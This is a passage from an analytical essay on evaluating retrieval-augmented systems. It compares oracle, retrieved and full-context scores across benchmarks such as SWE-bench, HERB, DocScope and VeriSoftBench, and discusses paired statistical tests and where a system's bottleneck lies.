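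The ten groups contained 16 questions in total, so a single lucky guess could make a group invalid. When Xia increased the sample to 500 questions, only 5 of 46 groups dropped out. A small positive denominator also makes $R$ overly sensitive to small changes in score. If the no-context score is 0.72 and the oracle score is 0.75, a change of 0.01 in the retrieved score changes $R$ by about 0.33. For these reasons, Xia bases conclusions about a whole dataset on the plain scores for all its questions and uses $R$ only as supporting evidence.

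### Chance of finding times chance of solving

If a system must first find the right material and then solve the task, a simple way to predict its success rate is to multiply the chance of finding the material by the oracle score, which estimates the chance of solving the task with that material. *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) writes this product as $P_{\text{ret}} \cdot P_{\text{gen}}$ and treats the chance of answering from memory separately.

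SWE-bench allows a simple test. Jimenez and colleagues report, for three limits on input length, how often BM25 retrieved every file that the reference fix edited and how many issues Claude 2 resolved. Claude 2 resolved 4.8% of issues when given the oracle files, so the predicted rate at each limit is 4.8% times the retrieval rate.

| Input limit (tokens) | BM25 found every edited file | Predicted success | Observed success |
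|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 26.1% | 1.25% | 1.96% |
| 27,000 | 39.8% | 1.91% | 1.87% |
| 50,000 | 45.9% | 2.20% | 1.22% |

The model predicts 29, 44 and 51 solved issues, while Claude 2 solved 45, 43 and 28. The match in the middle row is a coincidence, since the predictions rise with the limit while the results fall. SWE-Llama 13b did even worse compared with its predictions. Its oracle rate of 4.0% implies a rise from about 1.0% to 1.8%, but it scored 0.70%, 0.48% and zero.

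To see why the product fails, let $F$ mean that the search found everything in the oracle context. The success rate is then exactly

$$S_c=P(F)\,P(\text{solve}\mid F,c)+P(\text{not }F)\,P(\text{solve}\mid \text{not }F,c)$$

The product model replaces $P(\text{solve}\mid F,c)$ with the oracle score and assumes that the language model never solves a task when the search misses something.

The replacement does not account for distractors. At 50,000 tokens, BM25 found all the edited files for about 1,053 issues. Claude 2 solved 28 issues in total at that length, so it solved at most 2.7% of those 1,053, well below its oracle score of 4.8%. Jimenez and colleagues attribute the gap to the surrounding code, as they do with whole oracle files.

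The replacement also assumes that the tasks where the search succeeds are of average difficulty. That's unlikely at 13,000 tokens, because the edited files only fit if they are fairly short, and Claude 2 did better on shorter inputs. With oracle files, it resolved 7.8% of the issues in the shorter half of the benchmark. If all 45 of its successes at 13,000 tokens came from the 599 or so issues with every file present, its rate on those was 7.5%. Easier tasks could therefore explain the entire excess over the prediction.

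Some of the successes may instead have come from issues where BM25 missed a file, since a valid patch can differ from the reference fix and the model may remember the project from training. BM25 found at least one edited file for 34.8%, 51.3% and 58.4% of issues. If we counted all of those searches as successful, the prediction for 50,000 tokens would be 2.80%, even further from the result.

Sourati and colleagues tested this more directly with current models. Excluding chart questions, they compared 886 questions for which the search found every oracle page with 153 for which it missed at least one. When the search found every oracle page, the two Claude models and GPT-6 Astra scored only 1.9 to 4.2 points lower than with the oracle pages alone. For these models, the oracle score is a fair estimate of the chance of solving a question once the search has found every oracle page. Gemini 2.5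 Flash scored 25.9 points lower under the same condition, so its oracle score overestimates that chance.

When a page was missing, the Claude models and GPT-6 Astra lost 35 to 39 points. That drop is probably much smaller than their oracle scores on those questions, so they must still have answered many of them correctly. Memory is one possible source of such answers, so *RARE* (2026) sorts questions by whether the model can answer them from memory and by whether the search found all the evidence. On general Wikipedia questions, the ones the model could answer from memory overlapped so much with the ones for which the search found all the evidence that retrieval added only about 7 points to the model's accuracy.

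Multiplying the chances can still be useful if we measure the chance of solving on real retrieved text; the error comes from using the oracle score instead. *Decide Then Retrieve* measures it on retrieved text, defining $P_{\text{gen}}$ to include the model's robustness to noise.

### Scores above the oracle

The oracle score may be lower than a model's true ceiling, which is its best score over all possible inputs. The oracle context is only one of those inputs, and another may work better. Researchers still often describe the oracle score as a limit. *Decomposing Retrieval Failures in RAG for Long-Document Financial Question Answering* calls its oracle conditions "empirical upper bounds", and *Chain-of-Memory* (2026) treats the oracle score as a ceiling for its memory system.

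In Xia's experiment, Qwen2.5-14B scored higher on the synthetic questions with retrieved chunks (0.975) than with oracle context (0.903), for an $R$ of 1.08. Xia suggests that annotated evidence can omit helpful neighboring sentences or alternative names, which a retrieved chunk may include.

The form of the material matters too. *Thought-Retriever* (2026) describes a system that condenses retrieved text into short statements before the model answers. On questions about academic papers, the system scored an F1 of 0.290, compared with 0.278 when the same model received the original gold passages under the same input length limit. The lead is small, and the paper attributes it to condensed statements fitting more information into the limited space.

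Sourati and colleagues found a much larger effect. GPT-5.4 scored 27.7% on questions about tables in financial reports, even with the oracle pages. When they added typed copies of the relevant tables, it scored 68.5%. In principle, everything in the copies was already on the pages, although the copies also showed the model which tables to read.

The choice of gold document can also change the oracle score. *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) tests a question-answering system that scored 58.57 with ordinary retrieval. With the document that the TriviaQA dataset supplies for each question, it scored 60.61, an oracle gap of about 2 points. With a supporting document from the training data of Pythia, an open language model, it scored 68.28. The gap grew to almost 10 points even though the retriever was equally good in both comparisons.

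Any limit the oracle score sets applies only to the model tested and the way it was used. In *Chain-of-Memory*, Gemini 2.5 Pro read entire chat histories and scored 89.20%, beating two smaller models that were given only the gold evidence. SWE-agent did far better on SWE-bench than Claude 2 did when given the oracle files, and agents have beaten the oracle setting on SWE-Perf, a benchmark for making code run faster.

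Full context isn't a ceiling either, because distractors can lower a model's score. *Chain-of-Memory* calls Gemini's full-context result "a robust upper bound", since no search can lose anything when the model gets the whole history. But *CoRA-Bench* (Pardawala, Sukhani and colleagues, 2026) tested the same set of chat histories, LongMemEval, on a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which answered 63.20% of the questions with the full history and 71.13% with a selection of at most 32,000 tokens. On BABILong, where the supporting facts are scattered through long books, the same model scored 31.13% with the full text and 46.20% with a BM25 selection.

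Pardawala and colleagues did not run an oracle condition, so we can't calculate $R$ from their results. On BABILong, however, the model scored 15.00% with no context and 12.07% with text that a compression tool had shortened without seeing the question. $R$ for the compressed text would therefore be negative if oracle context raised the score above 15.00%.

### Comparing the same tasks

Average scores can also hide which tasks a model solves under each condition. Suppose a model tries to fix each of 100 bugs twice, once with the oracle files and once with files retrieved by a search.

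| | Solved with retrieved files | Not solved with retrieved files |
|---|---|---|
| Solved with oracle files | 40 | 20 |
| Not solved with oracle files | 8 | 32 |

The oracle score is 60% and the retrieved score is 48%. The 12-point gap is the difference between the 20 bugs the model solved only with oracle files and the 8 it solved only with retrieved ones. Those 8 show that the oracle result for an individual bug isn't a ceiling on what the model can do. Someone who tried both inputs and kept whichever patch passed the tests would fix 68 bugs.

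The same two scores could come from a different table, in which the model solves 48 bugs both ways, 12 only with oracle files and none only with retrieved files. Trying both inputs would then fix just 60 bugs. In the other table, where the model solves 8 bugs only with retrieved files, it would be worth finding out what those files contained that the oracle files lacked.

Some of the 8 might be luck, since a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Running the oracle condition a second time would help settle this. If the model then solves about 8 of the bugs it failed the first time, the retrieved files probably helped no more than a second attempt would.

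Comparing the conditions task by task also makes the statistics more precise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) both recommend such paired comparisons. The standard error of a score, written SE, measures how much the score would vary from one sample of tasks to another. For the difference between two scores $A$ and $B$ with correlation $\rho$ across tasks,

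$$\text{SE}^2(A-B)=\text{SE}^2(A)+\text{SE}^2(B)-2\rho\,\text{SE}(A)\,\text{SE}(B)$$

Hard bugs tend to be hard with either set of files, so $\rho$ is usually positive and the last term reduces the standard error. The 12-point gap in the table above has a standard error of 7.0 points if we treat the two runs as unrelated and 5.2 points if we pair them.

McNemar's test is a common way to check whether such a gap could be due to chance. It uses only the tasks on which the two conditions disagree. If $b$ is the number solved only under one condition and $c$ the number solved only under the other, the statistic, in the form that *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives, is

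$$\chi^2=\frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

Values above 3.84 are significant at the usual 5% level. With $b=20$ and $c=8$, the result is 4.3, so the gap is barely significant. An unpaired test on the same scores would not find it significant. With $b=12$ and $c=0$, the same gap of 12 points gives 10.1, which is much stronger evidence.

With oracle files, Claude 2 resolved 110 SWE-bench issues and SWE-Llama 13b resolved 91, but Jimenez and colleagues note that Claude 2 solved only 42% of the issues that SWE-Llama solved. This means that both models solved about 38 issues, Claude 2 alone solved about 72, and SWE-Llama alone solved about 53. McNemar's statistic is 2.6, which is too low to establish that Claude 2 was the better model in this setting. Together, the two models resolved about 163 issues, or 7.1% of the benchmark.

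When the sample is small, a score above the oracle can be due to chance. In *Memory Depth and Reconstructed Context Width*, Andreev (2026) tested Grok 4.3 on 89 questions about long group conversations. The model answered 69.66% correctly when given only the gold messages, and 74.16% when given the full archive of about 70,000 tokens that contained them. The difference is four answers, and a paired test found it well within the range of chance. The longer input did not visibly reduce accuracy.

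Andreev compared 22 conditions, enough that some differences would look significant by chance, so he applied the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. The same problem arises on leaderboards. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six models on 1,497 shared questions and found that claims about their ranking held up only after accounting for both pairing and multiple comparisons. Even a study with only the four basic conditions has six pairs to compare for every model.

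## When a system fails, did it not find the information or not use it?

When a system gives the wrong expiry date for a dishwasher warranty, we can ask again with only the warranty leaflet and the receipt. If the model now gets the date right, the problem was in the original input, and a better search should help. If it still gets the date wrong, the model itself probably needs improving.

Over a whole benchmark, the same test splits the points that a system loses into two parts. With scores in percent,

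$$100-S_c=(S_{\text{oracle}}-S_c)+(100-S_{\text{oracle}})$$

The oracle gap, $S_{\text{oracle}}-S_c$, is the score lost to missing evidence and distractors. The remainder, $100-S_{\text{oracle}}$, is the score lost even with the gold evidence, because of the model's mistakes and any ambiguous questions or wrong reference answers. Researchers who have run this test on documents and long-term memory disagree about which of these two losses matters more.

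### A growing store of documents

In *MEGAMEM*, Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a search system for very large stores of company documents and wanted to know why its answers got worse as the store grew. GPT-5.4 answered the same 400 questions with stores of 20, 60 and 250 million tokens. In one condition it received at most 4,096 tokens of text selected by the search, and in the other the gold evidence.

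The search covers both the original text and short notes a language model has written about it. Song and colleagues tested two ways of writing the notes. MiniExtractor records single facts, rules and decisions, while FullExtractor adds summaries of broader topics. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Notes | Evidence | 20M tokens | 60M tokens | 250M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniExtractor | Retrieved | 84.00 | 78.25 | 73.50 |
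| MiniExtractor | Gold | 82.50 | 84.00 | 82.25 |
| FullExtractor | Retrieved | 70.25 | 66.00 | 56.25 |
| FullExtractor | Gold | 85.75 | 85.00 | 83.75 |

As the store grew, the scores fell by 10.5 and 14.0 points with retrieved evidence but by only 0.25 and 2.0 points with gold evidence, so Song and colleagues attribute most of the decline to the search.

They are probably right, but the steady gold scores are weak evidence for it. Adding documents to the store doesn't change the gold evidence for a question, so there was no reason to expect the gold scores to fall. A larger store also contains more documents that resemble the right one. GPT-5.4 might have received the right document but been misled by a similar one, and the gold scores would have been just as steady. The share of gold documents that the search found is better evidence. With MiniExtractor, it fell from 84.0% to 66.8%, which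 is more than enough to explain a 10.5-point drop in correct answers.

This conclusion also applies only to the decline. At 250 million tokens, the MiniExtractor system got 26.5% of the questions wrong. Gold evidence would have recovered only 8.75 percentage points of that, so most of its failures would have remained even with a perfect search.

At 20 million tokens, the two kinds of notes even lead to opposite diagnoses. With MiniExtractor, retrieved evidence did slightly better than gold evidence, so the search seemed to have no room for improvement. With FullExtractor, the search cost 15.5 points, although the questions, the store and the answering model were the same. (Differences of two or three points may be noise. The gold scores at 20 million tokens differ by 3.25 points between the two setups, even though the notes should make no difference when the model gets the gold evidence.)

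### Questions that need several facts

A search is more likely to fall short when it has to find several facts. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) used 609 news articles and 2,255 questions, each of which needs two to four facts from different articles. The ten text chunks that their dense retriever ranked highest contained at least one of the needed facts for 82% of the questions, but all of them for only 19%.

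In a sample of 50 questions, the top ten chunks contained about half of the individual facts, and they contained every fact for 28% of the questions. If the retriever had found each fact independently with a probability of one half, it would have found both facts for a quarter of two-fact questions and all four for a sixteenth of four-fact questions.

Banerjee and colleagues then had three models answer those 50 questions. In one condition, the models got the top ten chunks retrieved from the whole collection. In the other, they got every article that contained a needed fact, plus 20 distractor articles, about 58,000 tokens in total. GPT-5 answered 60% correctly with the ten chunks and 86% with the articles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 48% to 82%, and Gemini 3 Flash from 44% to 78%.

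These gaps of 26 to 34 points come from conditions that drew on different pools of documents, so they support the paper's title less strongly than they seem to. The retriever had to choose among all 609 articles, while the other condition started with about two dozen that were certain to include the right ones. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that the gap therefore isn't a direct comparison of searching with reading. The two dozen articles also aren't strictly an oracle context, since most of them are distractors.

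The results with more chunks are better evidence, because the pool stays the same. When the retriever returned 200 chunks instead of ten, it found every fact for 90% of the questions instead of 28%. GPT-5's accuracy rose by 16 points, Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 26 and Gemini 3 Flash's by 22. More complete retrieval closed more than half of each gap, even though the models received twenty times as much text.

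With ten chunks, GPT-5 answered 30 of the 50 questions correctly, although the input contained all the necessary facts for only 14 of the 50. It therefore answered at least 16 questions correctly from incomplete evidence.

The conclusion changes if a correct answer must also cite its sources. Banerjee and colleagues asked the models to cite the lines they relied on. Even with all the right articles in the input, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash gave the correct answer and cited every gold line on only 28% of the questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 8%. On that measure, most failures happen after the evidence has reached the model. The measure is strict, though, because a model fails if it omits a gold line that it didn't need.

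In a second test, on questions about scientific papers, both conditions used the same pool of 11 papers. On the 38 questions that had an answer, five models scored 0.05 to 0.13 higher (on a scale from 0 to 1) with all 11 papers than with the best selection of three retrieved paragraphs. On the 12 questions without an answer, every model did better with at least one form of retrieval. A model given three irrelevant paragraphs tends to reply that the question is unanswerable, which is correct for these questions. Including them reversed the overall result for GPT-5, which scored 0.48 with all the papers and 0.55 with the better retrieval method. A failed search can therefore raise a model's score if the benchmark contains enough unanswerable questions.

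### When gold evidence leaves many errors

*Context Selection for Hypothesis and Statistical Evidence Extraction from Full-Text Scientific Articles* (Koneru, Wu and Rajtmajer, 2026) tests four models on a harder task than answering a question. Each model received a finding from a paper's abstract and had to extract the matching hypothesis from the body of the paper, and then the statistical result that supported it. The dataset contains 2,257 papers from the social and behavioral sciences, averaging about 18,000 tokens each. The table shows average F1 scores for the four models.

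| Input | Hypothesis | Statistical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Full paper | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Five paragraphs from the best search | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Gold paragraph | 0.73 | 0.52 |

Koneru and colleagues conclude that extracting hypotheses depends heavily on the search, while extracting statistics is also limited by the model. But giving the model the gold paragraph raised both scores by about 0.23. The tasks differ in the shortfall that remained, which was 0.27 for hypotheses and 0.48 for statistics.

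Model errors don't account for all of that 0.48. Koneru and colleagues removed tables and figures from the papers, and some of the statistics may have appeared only there. The dataset also marks just one result per paper. In one case, the marked result was that people mentioned the basic mental states of out-group members less often than those of in-group members. The model extracted the same comparison for complex mental states, a real result with different numbers, and got only partial credit.

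The benefit of finding the right paragraph of statistics may also be smaller than 0.23, because the models received the correct hypothesis along with the gold paragraph. In the other conditions they worked from the hypothesis they had extracted themselves, so a mistake in extracting it could cause an error in the later step.

The most pessimistic result concerns small models. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) tested models with 360 million to 7 billion parameters on questions from HotpotQA and the mostly single-fact Natural Questions. Pandey first checked which questions each model could answer without context. For 756 questions, Pandey then gave the models an "oracle" passage from Wikipedia that contained the words of the answer.

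With the oracle passage, Qwen2.5-7B, the largest model in this test, correctly answered only 14.6% of the questions it had got wrong without help, compared with 8.0% with ordinary dense retrieval. Of the questions it had answered correctly without help, it got 41.6% wrong with the oracle passage and 51.2% with ordinary retrieval. Overall, the oracle passage raised its score by 4.2 points and ordinary retrieval lowered it by about 3, so the recovered fraction would be negative.

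Pandey concludes that the bottleneck for models of this size is using the context. The damage to answers the models already knew is good evidence for that. In a smaller test with a 3-billion-parameter model, retrieved text lowered the score even when the prompt allowed the model to ignore it.

The 14.6% figure is less convincing, because a passage can contain the words of an answer without supporting it. In one of Pandey's examples, a model replied that it could not tell from the context who wrote the music for *Phantom of the Opera*. Pandey counts this as a failure because the passage contained the name Andrew Lloyd Webber. But if the passage only listed him among the guests at a premiere, the model was right to decline. Refusals of this kind, where the model said it could not tell from the context, made up 24% of the 7-billion-parameter model's failures.

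The source collection covered only about 2% of English Wikipedia, so the best available passage may often have mentioned the answer only in passing. Many HotpotQA questions also need two passages, but the oracle condition guaranteed only one. Scoring explains a little of the low result too, since accepting correct answers inside longer sentences would raise it from 14.6% to about 21%. Xia's Llama3.1-8B, which is barely larger, reached an F1 of 0.649 on HotpotQA with full context. The measures differ, but it seems unlikely that models of this size are as bad at using good evidence as Pandey's figures suggest.

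### The same evidence with different models

In *Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data*, Choubey, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested several models under the same four conditions. Their benchmark, HERB, simulates a software company with 530 employees, 30 products and 39,190 items such as chat messages, meeting transcripts and code changes. One of its 815 answerable questions asks for the employee IDs of everyone who wrote or reviewed a product's requirements document. To answer it, a system has to find the document, look for feedback in chats and meetings, and match the reviewers' names to their IDs.

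In the two search conditions, each model worked as an agent and chose its own searches, either across the whole company or within the data on one product. In the other two, it received either all the data on the product or only the gold evidence. The scores run from 0 to 100 and average the results for four types of question.

| Model | Search whole company | Search one product | All data on one product | Gold evidence |
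|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.4 | 41.9 | 76.6 | 85.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19.0 | 34.8 | 58.7 | 76.9 |
| GPT-4o | 33.0 | 43.4 | 38.8 | 61.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 25.3 | 35.3 | 18.2 | 70.1 |

Choubey and colleagues call retrieval the main bottleneck, which is clearly true for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It lost 74.6 points when it searched the whole company's data, and giving it the gold evidence recovered 60.4 of them. GPT-4o lost 67.0 points, but gold evidence recovered only 28.8, so more than half of its loss remained.

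When a model receives all the data on one product, it is harder to say whether it failed to find the information or failed to use it. Llama 3.1 405B scored 18.2 in that condition, compared with 70.1 when it got only the gold evidence. No retriever had missed anything, so either the model failed to pick out the relevant items or the length of the input interfered with its work. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost only 9.2 points in the same comparison. A system built on Gemini could skip the search whenever the data fits in the input, whereas one built on Llama would still need a good search.

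When the model chooses the queries, search results also depend on the model. GPT-4o was the best of the four at searching the whole company and the worst with gold evidence. Even so, when Choubey and colleagues examined 50 of its attempts, they found that it tended to rely on the first result it got. In 21 of them, it used only the general text search, not the special tools for looking up employees, customers or code changes. A better retriever wouldn't necessarily have changed how the model searched.

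They also looked at 50 questions on which Gemini 2.5 Flash scored zero despite having the gold evidence. In 32 cases it had reasoned incorrectly, often by assuming that people who discussed an earlier version of a product had helped make it. In another 16 it had ignored part of the evidence. When asked which customer had the most active bugs, for example, it counted the bugs that had been reopened and left out those nobody had ever fixed. DeepSeek-R1 made the same kinds of mistake, and on 15 of its 50 questions it gave no answer.

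### Documents, pages and facts

Finding information involves several steps, which a benchmark can test separately if its annotations are detailed enough. *Decomposing Retrieval Failures in RAG for Long-Document Financial Question Answering* does this with 150 questions about the financial reports that American companies file with regulators. One question asks for the packaging company Amcor's net accounts receivable at the end of its 2020 financial year. The answer is in the balance sheet on one page of a long report, next to the previous year's figure.

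The study limits the search first to the right filing and then to the right pages. In every condition, the search selects five chunks and Qwen2.5-7B answers from them. The last column covers only the 50 questions that ask for a calculated or extracted number.

| Search | Right filing found | Gold pages found | Numbers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best standard method, all filings | 93% | 46% | 12% |
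| Gold filing only | 100% | 60% | 26% |
| Gold pages only | 100% | 100% | 34% |
| Trained page ranker, all filings | 95% | 55% | 30% |

The standard method nearly always found the right filing but missed more than half of the gold pages. A test that checked only for the document would have counted the search as a success. Even when limited to the right filing, the method missed 40% of the gold pages, because financial reports repeat the same kinds of tables and phrases.

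The study introduces a page ranker that learned from examples which pages tend to answer which questions. It got more number questions right than the ordinary search did, even when that search was limited to the gold filing, but the difference was only two questions. On the number questions, the ranker found 81% of the gold pages and the ordinary search found 68%.

When given only chunks from the gold pages, Qwen2.5-7B still got two-thirds of the numbers wrong. Better retrieval could raise its score from 12% to about 34%, but making the system reliable would also require changing the model.

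*DocScope* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) goes further by splitting the use of a page into steps. The benchmark has 1,124 questions about 273 PDF documents, which average 51 pages and contain many charts and tables. Human annotators marked the pages needed for each question, the relevant regions of those pages, and the facts stated there. In the oracle test, four models received first only the gold pages, then also the positions of the gold regions, and finally the facts as well.

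The gold pages raised accuracy by 4.1 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by 11.6 points for Qwen3-VL-235B, an open-weight model. Adding the regions helped very little. The facts gave every model its largest gain, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 92.0%, compared with about 70% with the full documents. Feng and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is reading facts correctly from a page. An examination of nearly 200 errors supports this, because models that found the right region but stated a wrong fact had usually misread a table, chart or piece of text.

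But the test may exaggerate how much reading matters. When a question needs only one fact, supplying that fact almost supplies the answer. The list of facts also identifies which numbers on a crowded page matter, so it removes some of the searching as well as the reading.

The gain from regions may also be small because Feng and colleagues described each region to the model as coordinates, which models are poor at working with. When the models had to mark the regions themselves, some marked them less accurately after receiving the gold pages, because they drew smaller boxes around the wrong rows. Cropping the image to the gold region would be a fairer test of whether locating the evidence matters.

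Even with all the facts, the smallest model, Ministral 3 8B, answered only 78.6% of the questions correctly. It had nothing left to find or read, so apart from any mistakes in the benchmark, the remaining errors must come from misunderstanding the question, reasoning badly or miscalculating.

### What moves the bottleneck

The table below splits the lost points for several of these systems into two parts, with F1 scores multiplied by 100. The benchmarks use different scoring methods, so the two parts can be compared within a row but not directly between benchmarks.

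| Task and model | Realistic score | With gold evidence | Oracle gap | Still lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company store of 250M tokens, FullExtractor, GPT-5.4 | 56.3 | 83.8 | 27.5 | 16.3 |
| Company store of 250M tokens, MiniExtractor, GPT-5.4 | 73.5 | 82.3 | 8.8 | 17.8 |
| Simulated company, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.4 | 85.8 | 60.4 | 14.2 |
| Simulated company, GPT-4o | 33.0 | 61.7 | 28.8 | 38.3 |
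| Hypotheses in papers, four models | 50 | 73 | 23 | 27 |
| Statistics in papers, four models | 29 | 52 | 23 | 48 |
| Numbers in financial filings, Qwen2.5-7B | 12 | 34 | 22 | 66 |

The oracle gap tends to be large when a strong model depends on a weak search. A weak model scores lower even with the oracle context, so a poor search can lower its score less. This makes search look less important than it would be for a better model.

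A larger collection makes the search harder because it contains more wrong material. In HERB, limiting the search to one product out of 30 raised all four models' scores by 10 to 16 points. Needing several pieces of evidence also makes the search harder, because a single miss can spoil the answer, and it probably makes the evidence harder to use. Feng and colleagues found that accuracy on full documents fell as the needed pages lay further apart, but their test doesn't show whether the evidence was harder to find or harder to use.

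The form of the answer affects how often a model still fails when it is given the right context. A model can often give a short answer after reading one sentence, but to report a statistical result it must get the variables, the direction of the effect, the statistical test and the sample size right. Requiring complete citations also makes failure more likely, as the low scores in the test by Banerjee and colleagues show.

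### The order of improvements

Even for one system on one benchmark, the apparent bottleneck can depend on which part someone improves first. A HERB system that uses GPT-4o to search the data on one product scores 43.4. Replacing GPT-4o with Gemini 2.5 Flash lowers the score by about 1.5 points, so the choice of model seems unimportant. But supplying the gold evidence first adds 18.3 points, and replacing the model afterwards adds another 24.0, so the model then seems to matter more than the evidence.

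Both orders end at 85.8. The better model's reasoning helps little until it has the right evidence, and a model that reasons better gains more from that evidence. Gold evidence adds 18.3 points with GPT-4o and 43.9 with Gemini. One way to divide the credit is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages each improvement's gain over both orders. It assigns 31.1 points to the evidence and 11.2 to the model. These averages fairly summarize the whole change, but they don't predict what either improvement would achieve alone.

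To see such an interaction, an evaluator needs at least four scores, from two models each run with the real search and again with the gold evidence. A model's oracle gap overstates how much the next improvement to the search will help, since no real search will find exactly the gold evidence every time.

Improving one part can also cause new failures in another. Song and colleagues added reworded versions of each question to their search, which raised the score on all five kinds of answerable question they examined. The score on questions about projects, for example, rose from 53.1% to 96.9%. Before the change, the system had correctly declined to answer all 16 questions that had no answer in the store, but afterwards it answered five of them.

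## What changes when the same information sits inside the full context?

Suppose a model correctly works out when the dishwasher's warranty expires from the leaflet and the receipt, but gets the date wrong when given all 400 pages in the household's folder. Both inputs contain the two pages it needs, so the error can't be a search failure. Unless the error was due to chance, the other 398 pages caused it. They make the input longer, they may put the receipt where the model overlooks it, and one of them gives the warranty term of a different machine. Comparing oracle context with full context measures the combined effect of these differences, but separating them requires further experiments.

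### Proofs with the whole repository in view

*VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran this comparison on 500 theorems about software. The theorems come from 23 projects written in Lean and concern, for example, whether a compiler preserves the meaning of a program. Each project defines its own terms, so a model can't rely on what it knows of Mathlib. On average, a proof refers directly to 11.6 definitions and lemmas (smaller theorems) from other files in the project, or 37.9 counting everything those depend on.

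Both conditions include the theorem, the definitions above it in its own file, and the library material needed to understand it. The curated context adds the definitions and lemmas that the known proof uses from other files, and any definitions those depend on. The full-repository context adds the definitions and lemma statements from every file. In both conditions, Xin and colleagues removed the proofs of these lemmas so that a model could not imitate them.

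In the 21 smaller projects, the curated context averages about 5,400 tokens and the full repository about 44,900. In the two largest projects, they average 6,300 and 2.9 million. When a repository did not fit in a model's window, Xin and colleagues put the curated material in first and filled the remaining space with other declarations. Both conditions therefore contain the needed material in every project.

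For each theorem, the general-purpose models wrote eight candidate proofs and had up to three rounds to repair failed ones using Lean's error messages. Goedel-Prover-V2, an open-weight model trained to write Lean proofs, had eight attempts and no repair rounds. The scores are percentages of theorems proved.

| Model | Curated context | Full repository | Oracle gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.0 | 34.8 | 6.2 |
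| Claude Opus 4.5 | 31.2 | 23.2 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.6 | 10.8 | 1.8 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 0.4 |

Claude's gap is 40 theorems, which is significant under McNemar's test however the two sets of solved theorems overlap. GPT-5.2's gap is only nine theorems. It would be significant only if the two conditions gave different results on 15 theorems or fewer, so it could easily be noise.

The gap also depends on project size. In the smaller projects, Gemini proved 47.6% of the theorems with curated context and 43.7% with the full repository, a loss of about one success in twelve. In the two largest, its success rate fell from 17.6% to 10.9%, a loss of more than one in three. Even the 10.9% overstates performance with the full repository, because Xin and colleagues used the known proof to decide what to keep when the repository didn't fit. Someone who had to cut 2.9 million tokens down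 to a model's window without that proof would probably lose some of the needed lemmas.

Xin and colleagues also write that the gap widens when a theorem rests on a longer chain of definitions. Their figures for Gemini don't really support this. The gap is 5.4 points for chains of one to three steps, 2.0 points for four to six, and 5.5 points for seven or more.

These gaps are small given how much irrelevant material the models received, possibly because some of the extra material helps. Xin and colleagues give the example of `soundness_to_u32`, a theorem about 32-bit whole numbers. The full repository also contains `soundness_to_u64`, the equivalent for 64-bit numbers. The known proof of the first theorem never uses the second, so the curated context leaves it out, but a programmer would naturally look at the 64-bit version for a pattern to follow.

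Xin and colleagues describe the 64-bit proof itself as the pattern, which seems to conflict with their rule of removing all proofs from the context. The model probably saw only the theorem's statement. The statement could still show how such results are phrased in the project and which definitions they involve, but it is a much weaker hint than a finished proof. Xin and colleagues present the example as an illustration and did not test whether it explains the small gap. A direct test would add only the analogous theorems to the curated context and check whether the score rises.

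Removing the surrounding material also did little to change how Gemini failed. About 49% of its failures began with a reference to a definition or lemma that doesn't exist, whether it had a few thousand tokens of relevant code or the whole repository.

### Lemmas missing from both contexts

A separate test suggests that the curated context lacks something important. Aristotle, a proving system from the company Harmonic, works inside a complete project that compiles, and Xin and colleagues could prepare 100 of the tasks in this form. A complete project also includes the lemmas that precede the target theorem in the same file, which both main conditions leave out.

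Gemini 3 Pro proved 41% of the 100 theorems with the full-repository context and 65% with the statements of these lemmas added. This 24-point gain is about four times the gap between curated and full context on the main benchmark. Aristotle proved 69% of the theorems.

The curated context contains everything that the known proof used from other files, but it leaves out the lemmas from the same file. Programmers often put a difficult theorem at the end of a file, after lemmas that contain most of the proof. If the known proof relies on three such lemmas, a model with the curated context has to think of them and prove them itself before it can finish. The task is still possible, because the instructions allow the model to prove its own lemmas and the context includes the definitions it needs.

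This weakens one of the paper's conclusions. Gemini failed on 59% of the theorems with curated context, and Xin and colleagues take this as evidence that finding the right material is not the only bottleneck. But missing lemmas may have caused some of those failures, and better selection would have prevented those. We can't tell how many, because the 24-point gain was measured with the full repository as context, on a subset of theorems chosen for its software versions. Some of the lemmas this added may also have served as hints without appearing in the known proof. A test that adds to the curated context only the same-file lemmas each known proof uses would show how many failures were due to missing lemmas.

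### Bug fixing without a short-context run

In *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing*, Raju, Ji and colleagues (2026) also guaranteed that the input contained the needed files. For each of 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified, they filled a 64,000-token input with code that BM25 ranked highly, including every file the reference fix had edited. Two small models had one attempt to patch each issue. Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B resolved 7% of the issues and GPT-5-nano resolved none.

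GPT-5-nano resolved 31% of 100 issues when it worked as an agent that could run commands in the repository. Raju and colleagues conclude that current models can't reason over inputs of this length, and that agents succeed by dividing the work into short steps.

The experiment can't establish this, because it has no run in which the same models receive only the needed files. GPT-5-nano's two scores come from setups that differ in more than input length. The agent could run code, read the errors and try again, while the single attempt had to be right the first time. The single attempt also had to follow the strict format of a patch, which states the line numbers of each change. Many of the failed patches had wrong line numbers or referred to files that didn't exist. Either error can make a patch fail even if its new code is correct.

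The published results don't show how much the surrounding code contributed to GPT-5-nano's score of zero with the full context. If the model had also scored zero with only the needed files, context length would not explain the failure. If it had scored 25% with only those files, the surrounding code would explain most of the loss.

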